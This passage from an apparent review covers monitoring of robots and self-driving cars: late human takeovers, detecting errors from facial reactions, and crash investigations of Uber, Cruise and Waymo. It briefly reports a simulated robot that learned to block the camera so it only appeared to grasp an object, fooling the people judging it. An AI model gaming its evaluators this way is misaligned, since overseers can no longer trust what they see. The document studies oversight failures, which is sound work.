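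The LfDI car crashed or left the road in 34% of highway runs. This rose to 58% when Zhu and colleagues replaced the operators' answers with the level of delay the operators had been told to aim for. A rough answer given afterwards therefore seems to recover some of the information lost through delay. LfDI's advantage over EIL was much smaller in the other two driving tests. The LfDI car crashed or left the road in 24% of roundabout runs, compared with 30% for EIL, and in 40% of intersection runs, compared with 44% for EIL.

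### Why people step in late

Zhu and colleagues list three problems that appeared while they collected data. Operators got distracted, small errors became visible only as they accumulated, and operators grew more confident that the robot would recover. Operators sometimes did not react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the car would correct it. The section on road vehicles describes inattentive safety drivers in real cars.

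To isolate the effect of delay, Zhu and colleagues had a program supervise a simulated humanoid, so they could control the timing of takeovers. With equal amounts of data, a policy trained on late takeovers earned 20% less reward than one trained on prompt takeovers, and its runs ended early about three times as often.

Some of the apparent delay may reflect how people normally judge a robot. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robots that were learning three tasks. To analyse the takeovers, they trained a reference model that estimates how close the robot is to success and how good each possible action is. The robot's actions just before a takeover scored about as well as its actions at other times. Takeovers differed in that the robot had made little progress, or moved further from success, over the preceding steps.

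If people take over because progress has stalled, a monitor would do better to learn from the whole period without progress than to blame the last action before the takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that usually takes over when progress over a fixed number of steps falls below a threshold. Tests with this supervisor ranked six learning methods in the same order as tests with real people, but tests with a supervisor that responded to single bad actions did not. This is encouraging, although the tests with real people involved only four participants and two tasks.

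An operator may take over even when the robot's approach would have worked. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people sometimes corrected the robot towards a different solution from the one it eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. Both can work, and another operator might prefer the robot's way. A monitor that treats every takeover as a failure could therefore learn to raise alarms about harmless differences in technique.

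### Competent robots and clear movements

People's judgements also depend on how well the robot has performed so far. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it made 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Participants could push the arm whenever they thought it needed correcting. Without corrections, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the others.

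People corrected the competent robot earlier than the less competent one, although Wang and colleagues had expected them to trust it and correct it later. When the arm took a direct path, people first corrected the competent robot with 14% of its planned path remaining, on average, and the less competent one with 5%. The difference was similar when the arm exaggerated its movements to reveal its target early, but not when it moved misleadingly.

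Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Alternatively, people may have lost enthusiasm for correcting the poor robot. They had been told it was learning from them, but it followed a fixed plan and never improved.

This seems to conflict with the idea that people react later as a robot improves, but the settings were different. Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues worked for a single session and expected extra pay for successful attempts, while growing trust is more of a concern when someone supervises a robot for weeks. In either case, what a takeover means can change as the policy improves, so a monitor trained on early takeovers may need new labels later.

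The study's results on missed corrections are harder to interpret. It reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the less competent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's. Each person with the less competent robot saw 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes. If they missed 11.3% of the failures, or about five, then failures would make up at least a quarter of the attempts they left uncorrected, but the study reports 4.1%.

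The figures fit the design much better if the paper accidentally swapped these two measures. People would then have missed 4.1% of the less competent robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's, which reverses the finding. The paper also reports more unnecessary corrections of the competent robot, at 9.8% of its planned successes compared with 2.0% for the less competent robot. The timing results are more reliable because they don't depend on these rates. However, Wang and colleagues treated repeated corrections by the same person as independent, which exaggerates the statistical significance of these results.

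Clearer movements did not significantly improve people's accuracy in deciding whether to correct the robot. The study had only ten people for each combination of competence and movement style, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

### Poor takeovers on humanoids

Even a well-timed takeover can be clumsy. *ROVE* (2026) describes takeovers of a humanoid robot with 50 controlled dimensions, including its body joints and both hands. When a supervisor sees that the robot is likely to fail, the robot pauses while an operator in a virtual-reality headset tries to match its pose. The operator then controls the robot by moving their own body, but cannot feel what its hands touch.

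Even skilled operators often begin a takeover by hesitating, pulling the hand back or continuing from a bad position. ROVE calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows. On both tasks tested, erasing marks from a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, a policy trained with HG-DAgger on every takeover action became hesitant and succeeded less often than the original policy, which was trained only on demonstrations.

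ROVE therefore places its penalty at the end of the adaptation stage instead of at the start of the takeover. With other settings equal, the later penalty gave 65% success on the whiteboard, compared with 50% for the earlier one. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference is three successes and could easily be chance. The full method, which also uses fewer future steps to measure progress, reached 80%.

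Like GAINS, ROVE learns the range of possible outcomes, not only the average. GAINS gives extra weight to bad outcomes so that the robot chooses safer actions while it is still learning. ROVE favours good outcomes, because the average over many fumbled takeovers would underestimate how well the robot could recover from a given position.

The adaptation stage creates another labelling problem for a monitor. The operator is in control, but the robot may still be close to failure. If the monitor treats everything after the takeover as safe, it will learn to classify near-failures, such as an awkward hand beside a tilting cup, as normal.

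### What repeated judgements can add

Suppose a person judges whether each action is right or wrong, and makes errors at the same rate *e* for both kinds of action. A judgement of "wrong" multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by (1 − *e*)/*e*. At an error rate of 10%, the odds rise ninefold. At 50%, they don't change, so the judgement provides no information.

The table also gives the number of bits of information in each judgement. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The last two columns show how often a majority would be wrong if each judgement had the same error rate and the errors were independent.

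| Error rate of one judgement | Change in odds | Information | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | × 9 | 0.53 bits | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | × 2.3 | 0.12 bits | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | × 1.5 | 0.03 bits | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 50% | × 1 | 0 bits | 50% | 50% |

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, found the same limit in simulation. A program acted as the teacher, judging every action of a robot sorting objects or navigating a maze. The robot learned both tasks from these judgements alone when the error rate was below 50%, but not reliably at 50% or above. The errors were random at every step, so they tended to cancel out as the robot repeated the task.

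Informative feedback can also do harm. Najar and colleagues gave the maze robot extra signals indicating which of four directions to take. When 30% of the signals were wrong, 99% of training sessions finished within 253 steps, compared with 393 without signals. When half were wrong, the figure rose to 1,756 steps. A signal that is right half the time is still better than a random guess among four directions, but this robot's learning method could not make good use of it.

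An operator who takes over a failing robot 33 steps late is right about the rollout, but the label on the last step may be wrong. Marking a recording five times and averaging the marks would reduce random variation in the timing, but not a consistent delay.

Asking more people helps only to the extent that they make different errors. Suppose the camera angle misleads everyone in 10% of rollouts, and each person independently misjudges 20% of the rest. One person is then wrong in 28% of rollouts, and a majority of five is wrong in about 15%. As the group grows, the error rate approaches 10% but cannot fall below it, because the camera angle still misleads everyone in those rollouts.

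In *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), OpenAI described training simulated robots from people's judgements of short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Anyone watching from that angle could mistake this for a grasp, and training rewarded the robot for causing that mistake.

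OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A second camera or a touch sensor in the hand could also have revealed the gap between the hand and the object. Five more people watching the original video would probably have approved the same false grasp.

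## Facial and other involuntary reactions to robot errors

Operators decide when to take over, but people also react to a robot's mistakes without meaning to. They frown, laugh, lean in for a better look or mutter "oh no". A robot that recognised these reactions could notice an error before anyone reported it. The method needs no test of whether the task succeeded and no access to the robot's policy. Like a corrective push on the robot's arm, these reactions could in principle also reveal that the robot has the wrong objective.

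### From a facial movement to a question

In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a system that detects a robot arm's errors from the facial reactions of the person working alongside it. Two cameras film the person, and the program OpenFace measures their action units, which are movements of individual facial muscles, such as lowering the brow. A classifier trained on people's reactions to robot errors in an earlier study then labels whether the person's expression at each moment looks like a response to an error. The system registers a possible error if expressions in more than half of the last four seconds were labelled as error responses.

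Faces move all the time, so this smoothing prevents many false alarms, but it also causes a delay. *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022) describes an earlier detector of this type in more detail. Three times a second, a small neural network turned 17 action units into a score between 0 and 1. The detector added up the latest 11 scores and raised an alarm if the total reached 6. A twitch that produced three scores of 0.9 would total only 2.7. A frown that scored 0.9 at every step would raise the alarm after seven steps, or about 2.3 seconds, when the total reached 6.3.

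The 2025 system also uses a language model to sort what the person says into requests, reports of errors, answers to the robot's questions, possible reactions to an error and irrelevant talk. If the system detects a facial or spoken reaction while the robot is moving or within three seconds after it has moved, the robot pauses and asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Is everything going according to plan?" The system ignores reactions at other times.

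If the person says something is wrong, the robot apologises and starts a pre-programmed recovery. If they say nothing is wrong, the system makes its face detector less sensitive for a while. A false alarm therefore requires only a short pause and an answer from the person, which is much less disruptive than the resets in RESCUE.

### How much the reactions contributed

Stiber and colleagues compared this robot with one that relied entirely on people to report errors. Twenty-eight participants, 14 with each robot, built a bench from pipes and then told the robot how to pack objects into two boxes. During assembly, the robot failed to grasp one pipe and fetched another of the wrong colour. During packing, it put a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies and stopped for seven seconds while holding some earbuds.

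| | Assembly | Packing |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot that detects reactions** | | |
| Errors detected, including through reports | 100% | 100% |
| Errors detected through reactions | 38.5% | 53.8% |
| Average delay, all detections | 9.0 s | 4.8 s |
| Average delay, through reactions | 7.7 s | 5.4 s |
| Average delay, through reports | 9.8 s | 4.0 s |
| **Robot that relies on reports** | | |
| Errors detected | 100% | 91.7% |
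| Average delay | 11.2 s | 6.7 s |

The 100% detection rate is for the whole system, which also detects errors when people say that the robot has made a mistake. Reactions accounted for at most about half of the detections, although they might have revealed more errors if people had not reported those errors first. The percentages also cover only errors that participants noticed, so an unnoticed error would not count as a miss.

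The robot that detected reactions was about two seconds faster on both tasks. In packing, however, reactions came no sooner than reports, and people reported errors sooner than they did with the other robot. Stiber and colleagues suggest that the robot's questions encouraged people to speak up promptly. The system may also have detected some errors before slower participants reported them, leaving mostly quick reports in the average. Questions can also prompt people to report errors they would otherwise not have mentioned. One participant doubted that the robot could fix a mistake and had not planned to report it until the robot asked how things were going.

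The 2025 study gives no false-alarm rate but reports that participants did not mind the unnecessary questions. The 2022 detector, which did not check its alarms by asking questions, missed no errors and raised an average of 0.61 false alarms per trial. The recordings averaged little more than a minute per person, so there was roughly one false alarm every two minutes.

Those figures come from 19 of the 23 people Stiber and colleagues recruited. All 23 noticed the robot drop a box, but two showed no visible reaction, and two others reacted every time the robot picked something up. The researchers left these four out of the training data and evaluated them separately. A detector that used only faces could not have detected the error from the two who showed no reaction, however good its classifier.

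### The ERR@HRI challenges

Most studies in this field use their own recordings, which makes their results hard to compare. The ERR@HRI challenges give competing teams the same data and test their models on people who are not in the training set. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Parreira and colleagues, 2024) used sessions with a robot that coached employees in positive psychology. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used conversations with a social robot or a voice assistant. *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) used webcam recordings of people watching short videos.

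The table shows the results of the organisers' baseline models. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23 | 42 | 45 in one dataset, 29 in the other |
| What models had to detect | Robot mistakes, user awkwardness, or either | Departures from the robot's design, or users' attempts to correct it | Whether a viewer is watching a failure, or expects a bad outcome |
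| Measure for ranking | Accuracy and F1 | F1 | Macro F1 for failures, AUROC for expectations |
| Baseline result | Balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.57 | F1 of 0.24 and 0.13 | Balanced accuracy of 0.50 for failures, AUROC of 0.56 for expectations |
| Entries | Three teams | Two teams, both above the baseline | Three teams, all above the baseline in at least one track |

The baselines show how hard the tasks are for standard methods, but the organisers' papers do not give the teams' scores, even for the best entries.

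In a 2024 competition to detect robot mistakes, the baseline model was right 71% of the time. Always answering "no mistake" would have been right 83% of the time, because mistakes took up only 17% of the test recordings. Wachowiak, Tisnikar and colleagues won with a group of fast time-series classifiers, described in *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI* (2024). Their model relied heavily on data about who spoke when, while data on posture made it worse. The mistakes included interrupting people and failing to answer them, which both show up directly in the timing of speech, so the model may have detected some of the mistakes themselves rather than people's reactions to them.

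The 2025 challenge defined error in two ways. Annotators found 414 occasions when the robot departed from its design and 224 when a user interrupted to correct it. The two overlap only partly, because users did not react to every departure and a robot can annoy a user while following its design. In the test set, the baseline detected 40% of departures with 163 false alarms, and 29% of corrections with 97. This implies that it found 34 of 86 departures and 9 of 31 corrections, so 83% of its departure alarms and 92% of its correction alarms were false.

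One dataset for the 2026 challenge shows viewers' faces as they watch 40 videos of failures by robots or people and six videos without failures. The baseline could hardly distinguish reactions to the two kinds of video. In the other dataset, the videos stop before the outcome and viewers predict whether things will end well. The model has to reproduce the viewer's prediction rather than the actual outcome, so even a perfect model would repeat viewers' mistakes.

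### Learning one person's reactions

People express surprise differently, so a detector might work better after learning how one person reacts. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, tested this with a neckband whose two cameras point up at the wearer's chin and cheeks. They used recordings of 25 people, who each watched 30 videos of robot failures, human failures and uneventful scenes.

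The best model was 65.8% accurate on people it had not been trained on, compared with about 58% for always answering "no error". When the researchers trained a model on 5% of one person's data and tested it on the rest, accuracy averaged 84.7%. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) reports a higher average of 93.5% for detecting errors with models trained on single participants.

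The 84.7% probably overstates how well the neckband would detect a new error. The researchers picked the 5% at random from the same recordings they used for testing. At 12 frames per second, that is one frame every 1.7 seconds on average, so the model had usually seen part of the reaction it was tested on. A fairer test would train the model on a person's reactions to some videos and test it on their reactions to others. A household robot would also have to make errors in front of its owner first, to collect examples of their reactions.

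### People who notice an error but do not show it

A detector can fail because its classifier is poor or because the person showed no visible reaction. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these explanations. Forty people each had six conversations about recipes with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. The robot sometimes interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or made an irrelevant comment. After replying to each utterance, participants pressed a button to show whether they thought the robot had made a mistake.

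Janssens and colleagues had 2,600 short exchanges, 27% of which the users had marked as mistakes. They extracted the moments with the most facial movement and trained several classifiers on them. The best had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The same type of model reached 0.78 on short internet clips of people looking obviously confused or neutral, so it could recognise confusion when people expressed it clearly.

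The researchers then showed 20 of the exchanges, without sound, to 17 people who did not know the original study. Six of the 20 contained a mistake according to the user. The observers were right 56% of the time on average. The best scored 70%, the same as someone who answered "no mistake" every time. The observers recognised half of the mistakes and wrongly reported a mistake in 41% of the other exchanges. Their agreement with each other was no better than chance.

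The most likely explanation is that many users noticed the mistake but did not show it on their faces. Better classifiers or more observers would not help with these users. But the problem may be smaller outside this study. The button gave users another way to complain, and the robot never responded to their feedback, so they had little reason to show displeasure. The observers also could not hear a sigh or a change of tone.

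The type of error probably matters too. A dropped box is sudden and obvious, while a robot that explains too much about a recipe may only be boring. Janssens and colleagues cite *Head and Shoulders*, in which Trung, Giuliani and colleagues detected a robot's technical failures from people's head and shoulder movements. The method worked less well when the robot broke a social norm, and some users did not see those breaches as errors.

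### A coffee robot in a university corridor

Participants in a laboratory have little to do except watch the robot. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making arm in a university corridor for about three weeks and let passers-by order from it without a researcher present. They analysed 39 visits by 49 people, 26 by individuals and 13 by groups. The robot made 43 planned and unplanned errors, such as failing to pick up a coffee capsule.

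People reacted visibly to 42 of the 43 errors (98%). This figure is not comparable to a monitor's detection rate, because the two researchers who coded the videos knew when each error had happened and looked for a reaction after it. A monitor has to infer the error from the reaction, which is harder. The table shows why by comparing people's behaviour in response to errors with their behaviour during the rest of the visit.

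| Behaviour | Share of errors that prompted it | Share of visits with it outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Physically helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Looking shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, since a visit lasted over five minutes and gave people more chances to smile than a single error did. Still, a smile is clearly weak evidence of an error. A grimace is much stronger evidence, but a monitor that relied on grimaces would miss about four errors in five. Reaching in to help is common and specific to errors, but it happens only after the person has decided to act.

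People also took an average of 18.8 seconds to react, compared with 0.5 seconds when the arm dropped a box in the 2022 laboratory study. The delays varied widely, so a few very late reactions may have raised the average. Some people were looking at their phones, and others may not have realised that a capsule was missing until the robot served them hot water. By then the robot had made several more movements, so a detector that linked the reaction to the latest one would attribute the error to the wrong action, which can also happen when a person takes over late.

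Some participants mistook correct behaviour for errors, such as when the robot gripped cups tightly to avoid dropping them, or stacked two together so that a full one would not be too hot to hold. Three of the seven people who came back for more coffee reacted visibly when the robot succeeded at a step it had got wrong before. One leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up.

People spoke far more in groups than alone, averaging 69 sentences per visit compared with three. Groups made informative comments, such as explaining the cause, for 96% of the errors they saw, compared with 15% for individuals. Groups also talked much more about things unrelated to the errors. A robot that serves one person at home would pick up less irrelevant speech, but it might not pick up anything useful.

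### Brain signals

When people notice an unexpected error, the electrical activity of their brain changes in a characteristic way that their face doesn't show. Electrodes on the scalp can record this change, called an error-related potential, in an electroencephalogram (EEG). In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used this signal to correct a Baxter robot that was choosing between two objects. If a classifier detected the signal, the robot switched to the other object. When the classifier was wrong, the robot's response could provoke a second error signal, and including this signal improved classification.

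When there are only two objects, ruling one out identifies the right one. A robot clearing a kitchen table has many more options, so it would still have to find out what the person wanted. Its owner would also have to wear electrodes while it worked.

### Surprise is not the same as harm

In their coffee robot study, Stiber and colleagues define a robot error as a mismatch between what the robot does and what the user expects. By that definition, the tight grip was an error for anyone who expected a loose one. But the grip did no harm, and a robot that stopped gripping tightly whenever someone looked surprised would drop more cups. People's reactions can therefore cause the same problem as novelty scores, except that the behaviour is new to the person rather than to the training data.

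As an invented example, suppose a robot makes 1,000 movements, of which 10 are harmful errors, 40 are harmless surprises and 950 are ordinary. The person watching reacts visibly to 80% of both the errors and the surprises, and to 1% of the ordinary movements. A perfect detector of reactions would raise about 50 alarms (8 + 32 + 9.5), and only about 16% of them would follow a harmful error. Better face recognition would not raise that percentage, because the detector already recognises every reaction.

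The yes-or-no question in the 2025 system handles this problem well because the reaction only has to prompt the robot to ask, and the person can then say whether anything is wrong. The robot would still ask about 50 questions for eight real errors, which may become tiresome after the first day. Stiber and colleagues tested the system in a single session, so they could not measure whether people tired of the questions or stopped reacting as they got used to the robot.

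Asking also does not help detect the two harmful errors in the example that drew no reaction. A person may not react because they are looking elsewhere, have come to expect the mistake, or see nothing wrong. For example, from where they are sitting, a robot hand may appear to have grasped an object when it has not.

The method can fail because of timing even when the person cares a great deal, as with the half-full coffee. The robot carries the cup smoothly to the sink while the owner is at the door, so nobody is there to react. The owner comes back a minute later and looks dismayed. If the robot finished more than three seconds ago, the 2025 system ignores the reaction. If the robot is now moving an empty cup, it pauses and asks whether everything is going according to plan. If the owner says no without explaining why, the robot may put the wrong cup back on the table.

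## Road vehicles: three cases of missed faults

Self-driving vehicles can also miss something important while driving smoothly with nobody watching. They are useful to study because governments investigate their faults in far more detail than those of other robots. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, can demand recordings and fine companies that withhold them. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA told the driverless-taxi company Waymo to supply video from 30 seconds before each possible violation, along with the car's planned paths and an explanation of its decisions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, investigates accidents and publishes timelines that can be accurate to a fraction of a second.

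### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at 39 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's sensor data and from a camera that filmed the operator, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

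The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The table shows how the software classified the woman and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
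| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Alert sounds, plan to slow gradually |

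The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software reclassified her, it lost the record of her movement. According to the NTSB, the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

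The changing labels were themselves a sign of trouble. A monitor could have scored how often an object's class changed, much as Sentinel scores disagreement between a policy's successive plans, and this score would have risen well before the software detected an emergency. It is unclear how many false alarms the score would have caused, because the NTSB does not report how often the labels of harmless objects, such as bins and parked cars, also changed.

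### One second of suppressed braking

When the software recognised the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a design feature Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, while the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it feared false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

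This fear was reasonable, because hard braking on a busy road carries its own risk. Over the previous 18 months, Uber had recorded 37 other crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking contributed to any of these.

The delay used up most of the remaining distance. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the emergency began, and it was travelling at 19.3 m/s (43 mph). The distance needed to stop is speed² / (2 × deceleration). Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², which gives

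19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 m,

so the software could not have stopped in time even without the delay. But Tempe police found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives 21 m. That is just short enough, if one ignores the time that brakes take to reach full force. By the end of the delay, the car had less than 4 m left.

Even then, hard braking would have made the impact somewhat less severe. Uber had programmed the car to brake at its maximum only if this would prevent a collision altogether. Otherwise, the car would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Because a death was at stake, the break-even false-alarm rate was far higher than for a robot arm whose faults only waste time, and Uber's design tolerated too few false alarms.

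The car gave the operator no audible warning when the delay began. A needless warning does much less harm than needless hard braking, so Uber could have set a lower threshold for warning than for braking, as long as warnings were rare enough that the operator would still pay attention to them.

Volvo, which made the car, had fitted a second safeguard, its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber had both switched off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and angle. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they show what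 the safeguard might have done at its best.

### The operator as the last safeguard

With the brakes held back, avoiding the collision depended on the operator. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it from about six seconds to about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

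The car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes in total, and she had spent 34% of that time looking down. Her longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds, during her first lap of the route, on the street where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for three seconds or more.

The operator could evidently respond fairly quickly once something had her attention, which suggests that the problem was inattention rather than slow reactions. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was about to hand over control, and she took the wheel three seconds later. Just before the crash, she started steering about a second after she looked up. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

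The NTSB describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely when it seems to work well. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. A person who spends an hour watching a car that rarely needs help has little to do and little reason to expect trouble.

Uber had made this worse. Less than five months earlier, it had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). It also rarely checked the recordings from the camera that faced the operator. That camera captured her 26.5-second look away from the road about 23 minutes before the crash. A program that tracked her gaze could have warned her or stopped the car on the first lap.

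Uber's precaution against false alarms and its reliance on a person therefore failed together. The one-second delay was tolerable only if the operator was ready to brake, but the operator could not safely relax unless the car braked for itself. If hazards appear at random moments, an operator who looks down 34% of the time will be looking away when about a third of them appear. The true risk is probably higher on a quiet road, where people are most tempted to look away.

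These figures describe one person on one trip, so they do not show how long supervisors typically take to notice a fault. To measure that, researchers would need to stage faults at known moments for many people who had been supervising for a long time and were not expecting a fault. Zhang and colleagues found variation in takeover timing, but their two operators were looking for failures, which is much easier than staying alert on a 74th lap.

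After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the software reclassified it, and to brake as hard as permitted even when that would only soften a collision. The company also put a second person back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's safeguards switched on. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is plausible, but the developers already knew which crash the software had to avoid.

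### San Francisco: a collision misread

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her too. According to Luu's notes on the legal review that followed, the taxi stopped, then started moving again with her trapped underneath. It dragged her 20 feet (6 m), and she survived with serious injuries.

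Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Their reports are less independent evidence than the NTSB's. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman (2024), who analysed both reports, notes that the published engineering report is redacted.

Exponent found that the taxi correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car until they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. When the taxi then hit the woman, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane after a side impact, whereas it should have made an emergency stop after a frontal one.

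Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind this decision. The taxi failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. The last error presumably mattered because a car that is wrong about its lane may keep moving towards a kerb it has already reached.

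Pulling over makes sense if another driver has scraped the door, since a taxi that stays in the lane blocks traffic and may cause another crash. But pulling over with a person under the car is disastrous. A detection rate would not reveal this fault, because the taxi did detect a collision but misdiagnosed it, and the diagnosis determined its response.

The taxi could have chosen a better action without a certain diagnosis. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, pulling over is justified only when the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. The taxi had just tracked a pedestrian being hit one car length ahead, and then lost track of her, so any sensible estimate of that chance would have been far above the limit. As in Tempe, the software failed to use what the sensors had registered moments earlier.

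People outside the company also depended on what it told them. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one of the department's reasons was that the company had not disclosed, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the taxi had moved forward and dragged the woman. A regulator who knew only about the first impact would have concluded that another driver mainly caused the crash, and would have had no reason to question the pull-over response.

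### School buses: violations found on other people's cameras

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station aired video of a driverless Waymo taxi going around such a bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

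The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review recordings from its bus cameras, which film vehicles passing while the stop arm is out. The district found violations by Waymo cars going back to the first week of classes in August. The recordings had contained this evidence for weeks, but nobody had searched them for driverless cars. No bus driver had reported any of the violations, according to a district police official quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

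Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes another case, which Waymo had found through its own monitoring. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and traced them to a recent software release.

Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. The new release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive off to clear the road. This is close to a wrong objective as defined at the start, because the car drove competently, its sensors worked, and it pursued a goal that people want in other situations. A monitor designed to detect erratic movements or collisions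 would probably not have raised an alarm.

The Atlanta car may have had a different problem. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reported that it came out of a side street and turned across the front of the bus. Waymo told the outlet the lights and stop sign were not visible from that angle. The faulty release also does not seem to explain every violation in Austin. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had counted 19 violations by 20 November.

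### Did the fix work?

Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December. The correction stops a car from putting the need to keep out of the way ahead of the need to stay stopped for a school bus.

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, complains of five violations since Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of these cars may not have received the update yet, but a car that passed a bus on 1 December would have had it, because the rollout had ended two weeks earlier. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) adds that Waymo refused the district's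 request to stop running at school-bus hours.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by 23 January 2026. That is four more in nine weeks, or about 0.4 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. Even allowing for school holidays, the rate seems to have fallen by about half or more. Part of the fall could be chance, because the numbers are small and there is no record of how many buses the cars met.

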